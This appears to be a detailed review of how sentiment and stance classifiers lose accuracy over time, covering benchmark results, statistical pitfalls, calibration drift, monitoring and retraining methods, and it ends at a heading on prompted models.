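The task in the 2024 overview by Alkhalifa and colleagues is to classify stance, meaning whether the writer believes in man-made climate change, denies it or is neutral, although the abstract calls it binary sentiment classification. An angry tweet about politicians who ignore global warming is negative in sentiment, but its correct label here is "believer". The results are useful for comparison with sentiment but aren't evidence about it.

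The training set had 35,739 tweets from 2009 to 2011, and each test set had 1,074. No team entered, so the organisers tested four classifiers of their own:

| Classifier | 2011 | 2015 | 2018–2019 | Average RPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | −13.1% |
| RoBERTa with continued pre-training | 62.3 | 59.4 | 55.2 | −8.1% |
| BERT | 61.4 | 56.9 | 53.6 | −9.9% |
| BERT with continued pre-training | 60.0 | 57.1 | 54.0 | −7.5% |

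The figures in the last column are half the published ones because the organisers added the two drops instead of averaging them. For RoBERTa, they report an "average" drop of 26.3%, which is the sum of a 10.8% drop after four years and a 15.5% drop after seven to eight years.

Ordinary RoBERTa lost nearly ten points by 2018–2019, even though its pre-training text runs to February 2019 and so covers most of the test period.

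Continued pre-training on climate tweets seems to have helped RoBERTa, which gained 3.6 points on the 2015 set and 2.3 on the latest one. BERT improved little. Its long-term loss shrank from 7.8 points to 6.0, but 1.4 of those 1.8 points came from a lower score in 2011. The organisers also added the extra text in stages and reported the best result from any stage, which overstates the benefit of continued pre-training. On two smaller practice sets of 450 tweets, RoBERTa's relative drop grew from 10.8% to 14.4% with the extra text, because its score rose by 2.6 points on 2010 tweets but only 0.2 on 2014 tweets.

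A BERT model labelled the training tweets, while people labelled the test tweets. The classifiers therefore learned any consistent mistakes the labelling model made and were marked wrong for repeating them in the test. This may be one reason they scored only about 60 even on tweets from the training period. It could also have contributed to the later drop if the kinds of tweet that the labelling model misread became more common.

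### Five tasks on Twitter

Ushio and Camacho-Collados fine-tuned ten models and compared out-of-time training with in-time training, which includes some tweets from the test period. The last column shows how much worse the out-of-time classifiers did on average:

| Task | Latest training tweets | Test tweets | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 March 2015 | 4–14 March 2015 | 4.5 |
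| Marking names | August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 |
| Telling apart the meanings of a name | August 2021 | August to November 2021 | 1.7 |
| Topic | August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 |
| Sentiment | December 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 |

Hate speech detection has the largest loss, even though it has the shortest gap between training and test data. Its test period begins the day after the training data ends and covers only eleven days. Many of the tweets are about particular events, and the published examples concern contestants on the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. A classifier trained on some tweets from those eleven days can learn whom people were insulting at the time. The 4.5-point loss measures how much that knowledge helps and is little evidence of how fast hateful language changes.

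Ushio and Camacho-Collados also counted how often in-time training corrected each tweet across 30 runs, using ten models with three random draws of training data each. It corrected 15 hate speech tweets and 44 tweets in the task on the meanings of a name in all 30 runs. It corrected no sentiment tweet in more than 19 runs, so there were no sentiment tweets that every model needed newer labels to classify correctly.

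The sentiment result is good news, but it should be read with caution. Every model's pre-training text covered 2018, and few of the in-time training tweets came from that year. The test set also had only 1,344 tweets. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 10% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is 1.7 points, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from newer labels.

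The sentiment data came from LongEval 2023. The test set matches the organisers' 2018 practice set in size and dates, so it may also have had emoji labels. Human labels might have given a different result.

### Posts about shares

On StockTwits, a social network for investors, users can mark their posts as "bullish" if they expect a share to rise or "bearish" if they expect it to fall. Guo, Hu and Yang (2023), in *Predict the Future from the Past?*, collected 418,893 such posts from 2014 to 2016 and treated bullish as positive and bearish as negative. They divided the posts by month, set aside 15% of each month's posts for testing, and tested each month's classifier on that month and the next.

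They trained the classifiers in three ways: on all the posts so far, on the current month alone, or by taking the previous month's classifier and training it further on the current month. The scores are F1 averaged over the two classes and 35 pairs of months:

| Classifier | Training posts | Same month | Next month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | All months so far | 69.9 | 68.9 | −1.0 |
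| RoBERTa | Current month only | 74.3 | 70.3 | −4.0 |
| RoBERTa | Previous classifier, updated | 80.4 | 77.9 | −2.5 |
| FinBERT, a BERT for financial text | Current month only | 71.0 | 65.6 | −5.4 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | Current month only | 68.7 | 63.1 | −5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Two examples in the prompt | 66.4 | 67.5 | +1.1 |

This design has an advantage over LongEval's because differences in difficulty between months cancel out. Every month from February 2014 to November 2016 serves once as the "same month" and once as the "next month", so the two columns of scores come from almost exactly the same test posts. The difference between the columns therefore shows the effect of a classifier being one month out of date, which lowered the scores of all the fine-tuned models.

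F1 fell most on the smaller class, negative posts. For RoBERTa trained on single months, it fell from 56.8 to 50.0 on negative posts but only from 91.7 to 90.6 on positive ones. Adding extra copies of the negative posts to the training data reduced the average drop in F1 from 4.0 points to 3.2.

Guo and colleagues suggest that opinion about a company follows its share price, which is a better explanation than a change in how people write, since a month is too short for that. The correlation between the monthly return and the share of positive posts was 0.40 for Apple and 0.46 for Tesla. The 30 words with the most influence on a logistic regression included expected terms such as "bulls", "bears" and "dump", but also company names such as "caterpillar" and "kellogg". A classifier that has learned that posts about Kellogg are usually bearish will do well until the share price recovers. Guo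 and colleagues also measured how much the link between words and labels changed from month to month, and BERT's performance tended to fall more when that link changed more (a correlation of 0.39).

Their conclusions about training are less convincing. They write that the updated classifier has the best same-month score but fails to generalise, and that training on all months is the most robust. Yet on the next month, the updated RoBERTa scored 77.9 and the one trained on all months scored 68.9, so choosing the classifier with the smallest drop would mean a score nine points lower. RoBERTa also did worse with all the posts than with one month of them, which is odd because the larger set includes that month. An older kind of network, trained from scratch, did much better with all the posts than with one month (71.0 against 62.2 on the next month). The problem may therefore be how they trained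 the pre-trained models, rather than the old posts.

Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce the drop without retraining. A small network flags posts that the current classifier will probably get wrong, and for those posts a regression combines the predictions of the last three monthly classifiers. This cut the drop by 26% to 32%, but the drop was only about two points by then, so next-month F1 rose by only 0.4 points for RoBERTa and about 0.6 for BERT and FinBERT.

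GPT-3.5's score did not drop on later text, but it was ten points below the updated RoBERTa's score on the next month's text. As Guo and colleagues point out, GPT-3.5's training data also covered 2014 to 2016, so it may have included information about which shares were about to rise.

The most recent financial study, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), compares ways of updating a language model year by year on a sentiment task built from 10-K filings, the annual reports of US companies. One method, which trains the model while keeping it close to its own earlier answers, raised accuracy on future years to about 62% by 2020, while accuracy on past years stayed near 50%. A reinforcement learning method lost accuracy on both past and future years. A third method, which rewrites the prompt without changing the model, mostly added general advice about financial analysis. The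 signal in these reports is weak and noisy, so the study is more informative about updating methods than about how quickly a good classifier goes out of date.

### Why the results disagree

The length of the gap between training and test data doesn't help predict which collection will show the largest loss. Hate speech classifiers lost 4.5 points with no gap, StockTwits classifiers lost about the same in a month, and the sentiment classifiers of Ushio and Camacho-Collados lost nothing in more than a year. Within one collection, a longer gap may well increase the loss, as it did for stance on climate change.

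The results disagree partly because the studies make different comparisons. LongEval tests one classifier on different tweets, while Ushio and Camacho-Collados compare two classifiers on the same tweets. If the later tweets are harder, the first method can show a six-point drop even when the second shows no difference.

The source of the labels may also matter. Classifiers in *Building for Tomorrow* showed only slight losses on the large emoji collection, and LongEval's baseline lost less with emoji labels than with human ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

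Subject matter seems to be the most important factor. The clearest losses came from collections about gender equality, climate change, a television programme and individual companies, while collections of tweets on mixed subjects showed small or doubtful losses. When everyone is writing about the same few people or companies, their names help predict the label until the news changes. In a random sample of tweets, no single name appears often enough for a classifier to benefit much from learning it.

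The single-subject collections also differ from the general ones in their labels, which cover stance, hatred or the expected direction of a share price instead of sentiment. Either the single subject or the type of label could therefore explain the losses. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to label ordinary sentiment in several years of posts about one company. If the classifier held up on those posts, the type of label would be the more likely cause of the other losses. A company that monitors sentiment about its own brand has the same kind of data, so it shouldn't assume that results from general tweets apply.

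Work from 2025 and 2026 has added little on this point. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* found its large drops on posts about COVID-19 and an election, which fits the pattern. *ParsHate* (2026) labels Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 for hate speech. Models trained on recent tweets did worse on those from earlier years, and training on all years gave steadier results, much as mixing months did on StockTwits. However, it tests hate speech detection, and mostly on tweets older than the training data, while a classifier in use has to label newer text. For general sentiment on Twitter, the latest tweets in LongEval are still from August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

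## What a stable score does and does not show

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 85% of a synchronic test set correctly, and 85% of a diachronic set from eight months later, with 1,000 texts in each. It is tempting to call the classifier robust to time and leave it alone. That conclusion depends on several premises, and any of them can be false while both scores stay at 85%:

| Premise | How the scores could match anyway | Check |
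|---|---|---|
| The sets are large enough | Chance hides a drop of up to about 2.6 points | Choose the largest acceptable drop in advance and see whether the 90% interval excludes it |
| The gap is long enough | A classifier that loses a point a year has lost only 0.7 points so far | Test on texts from one, two and four years later |
| The later texts are new to the model | Pre-training already covered the later period | Score only texts written after the pre-training cut-off |
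| Both sets are equally hard | Easier texts make up for a real decline | Compare the scores of people, or of other classifiers, on both sets |
| The test labels are right | The labels contain the classifier's own mistakes | Have people relabel a sample |
| Newer labels would not help | A classifier trained on them would score 89% on the later set | Train one and test it on the same texts |

Eight months is also an awkward gap because the earlier and later texts come from different seasons. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023), models fine-tuned on one month of news did relatively well on news from the same month in other years.

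The last premise affects only the decision to leave the classifier as it is. Agarwal and Nenkova trained a RoBERTa classifier on old labels for Amazon reviews. It did better on reviews from later years, but newer labels would still have improved it.

### Checking the difficulty and the labels

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) shows one way to adjust for how hard each period's reviews are to classify. Guan trained a separate classifier on each of 56 three-month periods of Yelp reviews, from 2008 to 2022, and tested each one on all the other periods. Guan then subtracted from each score the average score of all the classifiers tested on the same period.

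In the example, suppose that classifiers trained in various other periods average 82% on the earlier set and 86% on the later one. The classifier that scored 85% on both has gone from three points above the average to one point below it. Easier texts may not explain all of the four-point rise in the average, because some of the other classifiers may have learned from labels close to the later period, which would help them on the later set. Scoring people on both sets avoids this problem, provided that they understand the older posts as well as the newer ones.

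When another model supplies the test labels, mistakes it shares with the classifier can inflate the classifier's score. Suppose the classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 later texts, and the labelling model gives 50 of those the same wrong label but labels everything else correctly. The classifier then appears to make only 150 mistakes and scores 85% instead of 80%. The 50 hidden mistakes are all among the 850 texts on which the two models agree, so people could look for them by checking a random sample of those texts. A sample of 200 would contain about 12.

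Automatic scoring is less reliable where language has changed. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) tested language models on English words and phrases that emerged around 2020–2023. For translations of sentences with new words, scores from COMETKiwi, a leading automatic scorer, correlated at 0.49 with human judgements, compared with an average of 0.63 in a standard evaluation on ordinary text. Human judges ranked Microsoft's Bing Translator first of seven systems, but COMETKiwi ranked it fifth.

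Two recent studies of new words took precautions against this. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a judge from a different model family than the models it tested. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge with people on 1,000 answers, all about new words, and found 95% agreement. The same agreement on ordinary posts would be less reassuring, because if 5% of the posts used new expressions, a judge could mislabel every one of those and still reach 95%.

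### How an average hides a failure

Even if every premise in the table holds, the classifier may be failing on one kind of text. Suppose that 5% of the later posts use new expressions. The classifier labels 60% of these correctly, compared with 90% of similar posts in older wording. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by

0.05 × (90% − 60%) = 1.5 points

On 1,000 posts, the classifier makes 165 mistakes instead of 150, so its overall accuracy falls from 85% to 83.5%. Its error rate has quadrupled on the 5% of posts that are affected, but the 1.5-point fall in overall accuracy is smaller than the standard error of the comparison, which is 1.6 points. A 1.6-point rise in accuracy on the other 95% of posts would cancel the fall and keep overall accuracy at 85%.

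The smaller the affected group, the harder it is to notice the failure from the total. The last column uses the same formula as before, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall:

| Share of posts affected | Fall in overall accuracy | Texts needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 220,000 |
| 5% | 1.5 points | 8,900 |
| 10% | 3.0 points | 2,200 |
| 20% | 6.0 points | 560 |

Measuring accuracy on the affected posts directly takes far less data. About 30 posts with new expressions and 30 similar posts without them are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 90%. The later set in the example already contains about 50 posts with new expressions, so the tester doesn't need more labels but does need a way to find those posts. Listing words that are common in the later set but absent from the training data is a good start.

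The tester should choose the groups before seeing the scores. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% false-alarm risk for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a significant change when nothing has changed.

### New words

The clearest evidence that a single new word can cause a failure comes from translation. Zheng and colleagues had several systems, including GPT-4 and Google Translate, translate 100 English sentences with new words into Chinese. The systems translated 34% to 47% of the sentences correctly, and 67% to 73% when the researchers replaced each new word with a common one that also fitted the sentence.

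GPT-4 passed all the knowledge tests for 64 of the 100 words, but produced a good translation for only 53% of those 64.

Classifying sentiment is easier than translating, as one of the test sentences shows. Someone wrote that "doomscrolling through the fall of civilization" was having a negative effect on their mental health. One system translated "doomscrolling" as something like "doom rolling", which ruins the translation, but the sentence is still plainly negative.

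Recent models still have trouble explaining new words. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese expressions. The best, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.7% correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. Lee and colleagues tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that had appeared in the news since 2020, and average scores on most tasks were between 30 and 50 out of 100. Most of the models were released after most of the words appeared, so an early training cut-off can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest that new words are rare in the training text.

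Context helps a lot, however. For old words with a new meaning (the Chinese for "fish farming" now also means keeping several romantic prospects), GPT-5.1 gave a correct definition 54.9% of the time. It correctly identified which of four sentences used the new meaning 96.5% of the time. The second task may be too easy, because a model can pick the odd one out without knowing the new meaning. But a sentiment classifier also sees words in a sentence, so the definition scores probably overstate the problem.

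The Chinese results also include a failure that barely affects the overall score. GPT-5.1 explained only 5 of 23 expressions that people form by splitting a character into its parts, while Kimi-K2.5 explained 19. Matching Kimi-K2.5 on these expressions would have raised GPT-5.1's overall score by only 0.3 points.

Few studies measure sentiment directly. In *NeoN* (2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged the sentiment of new Polish words with 79% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 74. Without a score for established words, it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the words being new. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran the closest experiment. GPT-4o changed its hate speech label on 9.4% of sentences after they swapped in a new word. At that rate, if 5% of posts contained such a word, only about 0.5% of all labels would change.

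Testers can also use invented words, which no model can have learned in pre-training. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) describes a test in which models had to recognise tweets about opioids that used made-up slang. The test therefore measures how well models recognise such tweets from context alone. For sentiment, replacing the word that carries the opinion would be most informative.

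### Rare classes and particular customers

A rare class can deteriorate unnoticed for the same reason as a small group of posts. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022), in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, assigned subject labels to laws and biomedical articles. They compared random splits of the data with chronological ones. Micro-F1, unlike macro-F1, mostly reflects the common labels:

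| Documents | Number of labels | Micro-F1, random to chronological | Macro-F1, random to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws | 18 | 89.3 to 80.4 | 87.5 to 75.3 |
| UK laws | 69 | 78.2 to 69.2 | 45.6 to 36.6 |
| EU laws | 20 | 86.8 to 79.3 | 76.5 to 64.4 |
| EU laws | 100 | 77.6 to 68.4 | 49.8 to 40.4 |
| Biomedical articles | 16 | 86.5 to 86.0 | 75.9 to 74.9 |
| Biomedical articles | 112 | 71.9 to 68.6 | 48.2 to 47.1 |

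With the short lists of labels, macro-F1 on laws fell by 12 points and micro-F1 by 8 or 9, so performance dropped more on rare labels. With the long lists, the two measures fell about equally on laws, perhaps because many rare labels already scored so low that they couldn't fall much further. On biomedical articles with 112 labels, micro-F1 fell more than macro-F1. Rare classes are therefore worth checking, but their scores don't always fall the most. Guan cites a study of misinformation on Reddit (Stepanova and Ross, 2023) in which performance on later posts dropped mainly on the smaller classes.

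Accuracy can also differ widely between writers. *WILDS* tested a star-rating model on Amazon reviewers who were not in its training data, and for a tenth of them accuracy was 53.8% or less. Reviewers had about 75 test reviews each on average, so if the model were right about 75% of the time for everyone, chance would put the bottom tenth only about six points below the average. Most of the gap must therefore come from real differences in how well the model works for different reviewers.

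Part of it comes from how people use star ratings. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used the same reviews and gave the model 20 other reviews by the same writer as context. This raised both average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served tenth of writers.

These differences exist within a single period, but they also affect a test over time when the mix of customers changes. If a shop gains customers whose text the classifier often gets wrong and loses others whose text it also often got wrong, the average score stays the same, but the errors now affect different people.

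Accuracy can also fall sharply on a few days with little effect on an average over many months. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* reports an average accuracy of 73.2% on tweets about COVID-19, with drops of up to 23.4%. But its 9,874 tweets span more than 390 days, an average of about 25 a day. If the largest drop is a daily figure, chance could explain it, since the worst of 390 such days would typically fall more than 20 points below the average.

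### Confidence scores

Most classifiers also give a confidence score with each label. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the labels with a confidence of 90% are right. Calibration can get worse while accuracy stays the same, as in this invented example:

| Classifier's confidence | Texts | Right in the earlier set | Right in the later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 600 | 570 (95%) | 540 (90%) |
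| Less than 90% | 400 | 280 (70%) | 310 (77.5%) |
| All texts | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 850 (85%) |

A company might accept the confident labels automatically and have staff check the rest. The number of unchecked mistakes would then double from 30 to 60.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups the texts by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, the first group holds 60% of the texts and the second holds 40%, and their average confidence is 95% and 70% in both periods. Accuracy matches confidence in the earlier period but differs from it by 5 and 7.5 points in the later one, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 6 points.

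The best long-term evidence comes from medicine. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The model's ROC-AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. ROC-AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't change if every predicted risk is twice as high as it should be.

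In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before their ranking of patients had visibly worsened.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) resampled five text datasets to change their mix of labels. Under the strongest change, expected calibration error (ECE) rose for every system on four of the five datasets. One system gave almost the same labels each time it processed the same 500 texts, but its ECE varied by up to 1.2 points, so a small difference in ECE between two periods may be noise.

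Calibration does not always get worse with time. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks on adverts and found that, contrary to its hypothesis, expected calibration error (ECE) did not grow for any of them as the test data got later. However, the data covered only ten days. There seems to be no long-term study of calibration in sentiment classifiers, so a tester should measure it in each period.

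### What a stable result supports

Given the two scores of 85%, average accuracy on texts from this source, labelled in this way, probably fell by no more than 2.6 points over the eight months. If the company can accept a drop of 3 points, it has a good reason not to retrain at once, since retraining costs money and can introduce new errors. If its limit is 2 points, the test is inconclusive.

The result is very weak evidence about accuracy on small groups. If accuracy on all other posts stayed the same, a 2.6-point drop in overall accuracy could come from a drop of 2.6 / 0.05 = 52 points on a group that makes up 5% of posts.

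Repeated stable results are much stronger evidence. With 5,000 texts from the training period and 1,000 from each of five later years, the tester could rule out an average drop of more than about 1.2 points. The rival explanations also become less plausible. Easier texts could hide a decline every year only if they became easier about as fast as the classifier got worse. That is possible, since Amazon reviews seem to have become easier over the years, but it would be an unlikely coincidence on several websites at once.

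A stable result is also stronger evidence when the same method has detected a decline elsewhere. Agarwal and Nenkova found significant deterioration on news articles, and Ushio and Camacho-Collados found a clear loss on hate speech. Their sentiment results are therefore unlikely to look stable merely because their methods can't detect a loss.

Sentiment classifiers may also be somewhat stable over time because they combine thousands of clues, and changes in those clues may partly cancel out. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found this effect among intensive-care patients in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 risk factors had a significantly different link with death in different periods, but a model that combined them still ranked later patients well because the changes partly cancelled out. The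 changes may not cancel out completely in sentiment classifiers, though. Lukes and Søgaard blame words that changed polarity for the lower accuracy of classifiers trained on older reviews.

Even a long record of stability can't rule out a sudden failure. If each year has the same independent chance of a serious drop, ten years without one are still compatible with an annual chance of up to 26%. Similarly, Van Calster and colleagues would find a medical model's good results from tens of hospitals reassuring, but not a guarantee for the next hospital or for future patients.

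### Wording the result

This wording is too strong for the example:

> The classifier is robust to time. Its accuracy was 85% at launch and is still 85% eight months later.

If the tester has made the checks it mentions, this one is justified:

The classifier labelled 85% of 1,000 customer posts from January 2026 correctly, and 85% of 1,000 posts from September 2026. Average accuracy probably fell by no more than 2.6 points (one-sided 95% bound). All the September posts are newer than the model's pre-training text, and people labelled both sets together in shuffled order. On the 50 September posts with new expressions, accuracy was only 60% (95% interval: 46% to 72%). The test did not measure whether the September posts were easier or whether newer labels would help. The overall result gives no reason to retrain immediately, but staff should check posts with new expressions.

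## Watching a deployed classifier and updating it

A company that runs a full test once a year could go eleven months without noticing that its classifier has stopped working. Testing the classifier on a small labelled sample every month would reveal a sudden failure sooner. Some signals can be monitored without labels, but none measures accuracy directly.

### A small labelled sample every month

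Suppose a classifier scored 85% on 5,000 texts from its training period, and annotators now label 200 randomly chosen texts each month. Each month's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it will often move by three or four points by chance. If the classifier's true accuracy never changed, a monthly significance test at the usual 5% level would still give at least one false alarm in about 46% of years (1 − 0.95¹²).

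One remedy is to react only when accuracy falls at least three standard errors below the baseline, here to below about 77%. This rule would almost certainly catch a fall to 70% in the first month, but a fall to 82% would trigger it in only about one month in 25. Combining the monthly samples can reveal slower declines. Six months of samples contain 1,200 texts, which gives a 95% margin of error of 2.2 points on the change since the baseline.

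The sample of texts labelled to check the classifier has to be random. Corrections from staff or customers are free, but they come only from texts where somebody noticed a mistake. Annotators can also become stricter over the months, so each batch should include some texts they have labelled before.

### Signals that need no labels

The familiarity score compares the vocabulary of new texts with that of the training texts. Alkhalifa and colleagues also tested three other measures of this kind. One was the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words the two sets share divided by the number of distinct words in both sets combined. Its correlation with performance was 0.73 on gender-equality tweets but only 0.29 on emoji tweets. They prefer the familiarity score because its correlations were similar on all three collections. Larger samples contain more rare words, so a tester comparing months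 should use the same number of texts from each.

Vocabulary measures don't detect when old words take on new meanings. If "sick" turns from criticism into praise, the overlap between the old and new vocabulary stays the same. These measures can also change when the classifier's performance hasn't dropped. The vocabulary of the book reviews shrank over the years, but classifiers did at least as well on later reviews as on earlier ones.

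The share of texts the classifier labels negative is even easier to track, but opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a classifier labels 240 of 1,000 reviews negative. If it later mislabels 40 more positive reviews as negative and 40 more negative reviews as positive, it still labels 240 negative, but its accuracy has fallen by eight percentage points.

The share can also change because opinion has changed. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 Bangla comments from Facebook and YouTube in July and August 2024, when an uprising brought down the government of Bangladesh. They trained BanglaBERT, a BERT model for Bangla, on comments up to 5 August and tested it on two later periods. Between those periods, a flood became the main subject, and the true share of negative comments rose from about 47% to 56%. BanglaBERT's accuracy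 hardly changed, from 53.7% to 54.8%, and its macro-F1 fell by 1.5 points. An alarm based on subject or class share would probably have gone off when the flood began, but the classifier was already performing badly by then.

A drop in average confidence can show that the classifier is meeting unfamiliar text. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, flagged a document as different from the training data when no label had a probability above 50% and the probabilities were also uncertain on average. Their documents were clinical, legal and scientific, and each could have several labels. A two-class sentiment classifier always gives one class at least 50%, so it would need a higher threshold.

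Checking for low confidence misses mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence, and a word like "sick" can cause such mistakes. Liu and colleagues used confidence but also flagged documents with unusual content or rare technical terms. In sentiment monitoring, such signals are most useful for choosing extra texts to label. The tester should keep those texts out of the monthly accuracy figure, because they are not a random sample.

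### The December 2025 study

*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* proposes using a classifier's predicted classes and confidence to detect drift without retraining. It reports accuracy drops of up to 23.4%, but its data and comparison are too weak to show that time caused them.

The study dates its COVID-19 tweets to January through June 2020, a span of 182 days, but also describes them as covering more than 390 days. It says that people labelled the posts, but doesn't name an existing dataset, give the labelling instructions or report agreement between annotators. Readers therefore can't tell whether the labels were equally reliable before, during and after each event.

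The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time either. The study ran three ready-made sentiment models on posts from before, during and after each event, but it included no test set from the models' training period and no posts on ordinary subjects from the same weeks. Posts written during an election count may be more sarcastic or harder to label.

As with the COVID-19 tweets, chance could explain the largest drop on the election posts if it is a daily figure. With about 40 posts a day, the worst of 60 days would typically fall about 15 points below the average by chance alone, and the reported drop is 15.6%. The range given for the largest drop, 15.6% to 23.4%, doesn't help settle this, because its ends are the largest drops in the two datasets.

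The study introduces four measures:

- the share of the most common predicted class;
- the variation in confidence relative to its average;
- how often the predicted sentiment changes from one post to the next;
- average confidence multiplied by how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

The third measure rose from 47.3% to 56.5% during events. But if posts arrive in random order, it depends only on the mix of predicted classes, so it adds little to the first measure.

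The study reports that its method detected 100% of events, compared with 25% to 75% for four other methods. However, it doesn't report how often the method raised false alarms in quiet periods, and a method that always raised an alarm would also detect every event. The abstract links falling confidence to falling accuracy, but the correlation in the results (−0.82) is between confidence and the spread of predictions. The p-value for that correlation implies only about seven data points. The measures may still be useful, but this study doesn't show that they track accuracy.

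Alim and colleagues provide better evidence that an event can hurt a classifier. Their comments have timestamps, and two native speakers labelled each one, with a senior annotator settling disagreements. Four models trained on the early weeks and tested on later ones scored 19 to 28 points lower in macro-F1 than the same models trained and tested on a random split.

That loss is probably larger than the effect of time alone. The early weeks contain only about a third as many training comments as the random split. The 200,000 comments also respond to only about 2,000 posts, so a random split puts replies to the same post in both training and test data. A fairer comparison would use equal amounts of training data and keep all replies to a post together.

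### Ways of updating

Retraining on new labels has the best record. Agarwal and Nenkova measured the average gain over a classifier trained on the oldest Amazon reviews, and compared it with two methods that need no new annotation. The scores are points of F1 on negative reviews:

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | +4.7 | +2.5 |
| Self-labelling | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Continued pre-training | +1.4 | +0.3 |

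For self-labelling, they trained a classifier on the old labelled reviews and used it to label reviews from a later period. They then trained a new classifier on both sets. This gave about a third of the gain from new labels with BERT and over half with RoBERTa. The main drawback is the added computing, since the extra reviews required two graphics processors instead of one.

The self-labelled classifiers had more training reviews than the ones they were compared with, so part of the gain may come from the number of reviews rather than their date. Self-labelling the same number of extra reviews from the old period would have tested this. The same problem affects the most surprising result, that self-labelling beat new human labels for marking names in tweets. The classifier with human labels was trained only on the new tweets, while the self-labelled one was also trained on the old tweets.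 A classifier trained on human labels for both periods did better than the self-labelled one.

Self-labelling can also do harm. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* tested it on Trustpilot reviews in four languages, with five star levels. It also introduced a method of its own, MoTE. The scores are macro-F1 on the most recent reviews:

| Language | No update | Self-labelling | MoTE |
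|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.9 | 40.5 | 53.3 |
| French | 35.1 | 38.1 | 45.0 |
| German | 34.0 | 28.3 | 46.7 |
| Danish | 49.8 | 46.5 | 52.8 |

The study suggests that self-labelling amplifies the first classifier's mistakes on rare classes, especially where that classifier was already poor. Rare classes are a plausible cause, since the most common star level had 26 to 43 times as many reviews as the rarest. But French doesn't fit the claim about poor classifiers, because the first classifier was poor there and self-labelling still helped. Liu and colleagues found that self-labelling had almost no effect on clinical notes and scientific abstracts, and lowered macro-F1 by 4.7 points on laws.

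MoTE sorts the old reviews into clusters by content and trains several small networks, called experts. A router sends each new review to the most suitable experts, which also receive a measure of how far the review is from the centre of each cluster. MoTE needs no new labels, and it beat the unchanged classifier by 2.9 to 12.7 points. However, the clustering doesn't use dates, and the study doesn't report MoTE's gain on reviews from the training period. If that gain is just as large, MoTE improves classification in general rather than correcting for changes over time. The study also includes no reviews written after 2014.

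### Adding the date to the input

A developer can also put the year in front of each text, so that the classifier can learn that the same words mean different things in different years. Ninalga (2023), in *Keeping in Time*, did this for the entry that came second in LongEval 2023 (Cordyceps in the table of results above). Ninalga trained a first model on labelled tweets with their years, then used it to label other tweets, each given a randomly chosen year from 2013 to 2021. A second model trained on those tweets and then on the original labelled ones.

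Ninalga compared versions with and without the random years. The scores are macro-F1:

| Training | Same period | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-checked or emoji labels only | 72.7 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Self-labelled tweets | 72.1 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Self-labelled tweets, then original labels | 73.6 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Self-labelled tweets with random years | 72.8 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
| Self-labelled tweets with random years, then original labels | 72.1 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

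The full method (last row) did best after the short gap, but only by about a point, which is within the margin of error for test sets as small as LongEval's. Plain self-labelling did best after the long gap. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adding the year.

A classifier in use also has to label texts from years that never appeared in its training data. In Ninalga's example, the model's output for "I really do enjoy being single" was 0.510 with the year 2018 added, just above the 0.5 needed for "positive", and 0.495 with 2023. The label changed, but both outputs are close to 0.5, and the model had no labelled tweets from 2023 to learn from. Adding the year takes very little effort, but there is little evidence that it helps.

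### Switching to a prompted model

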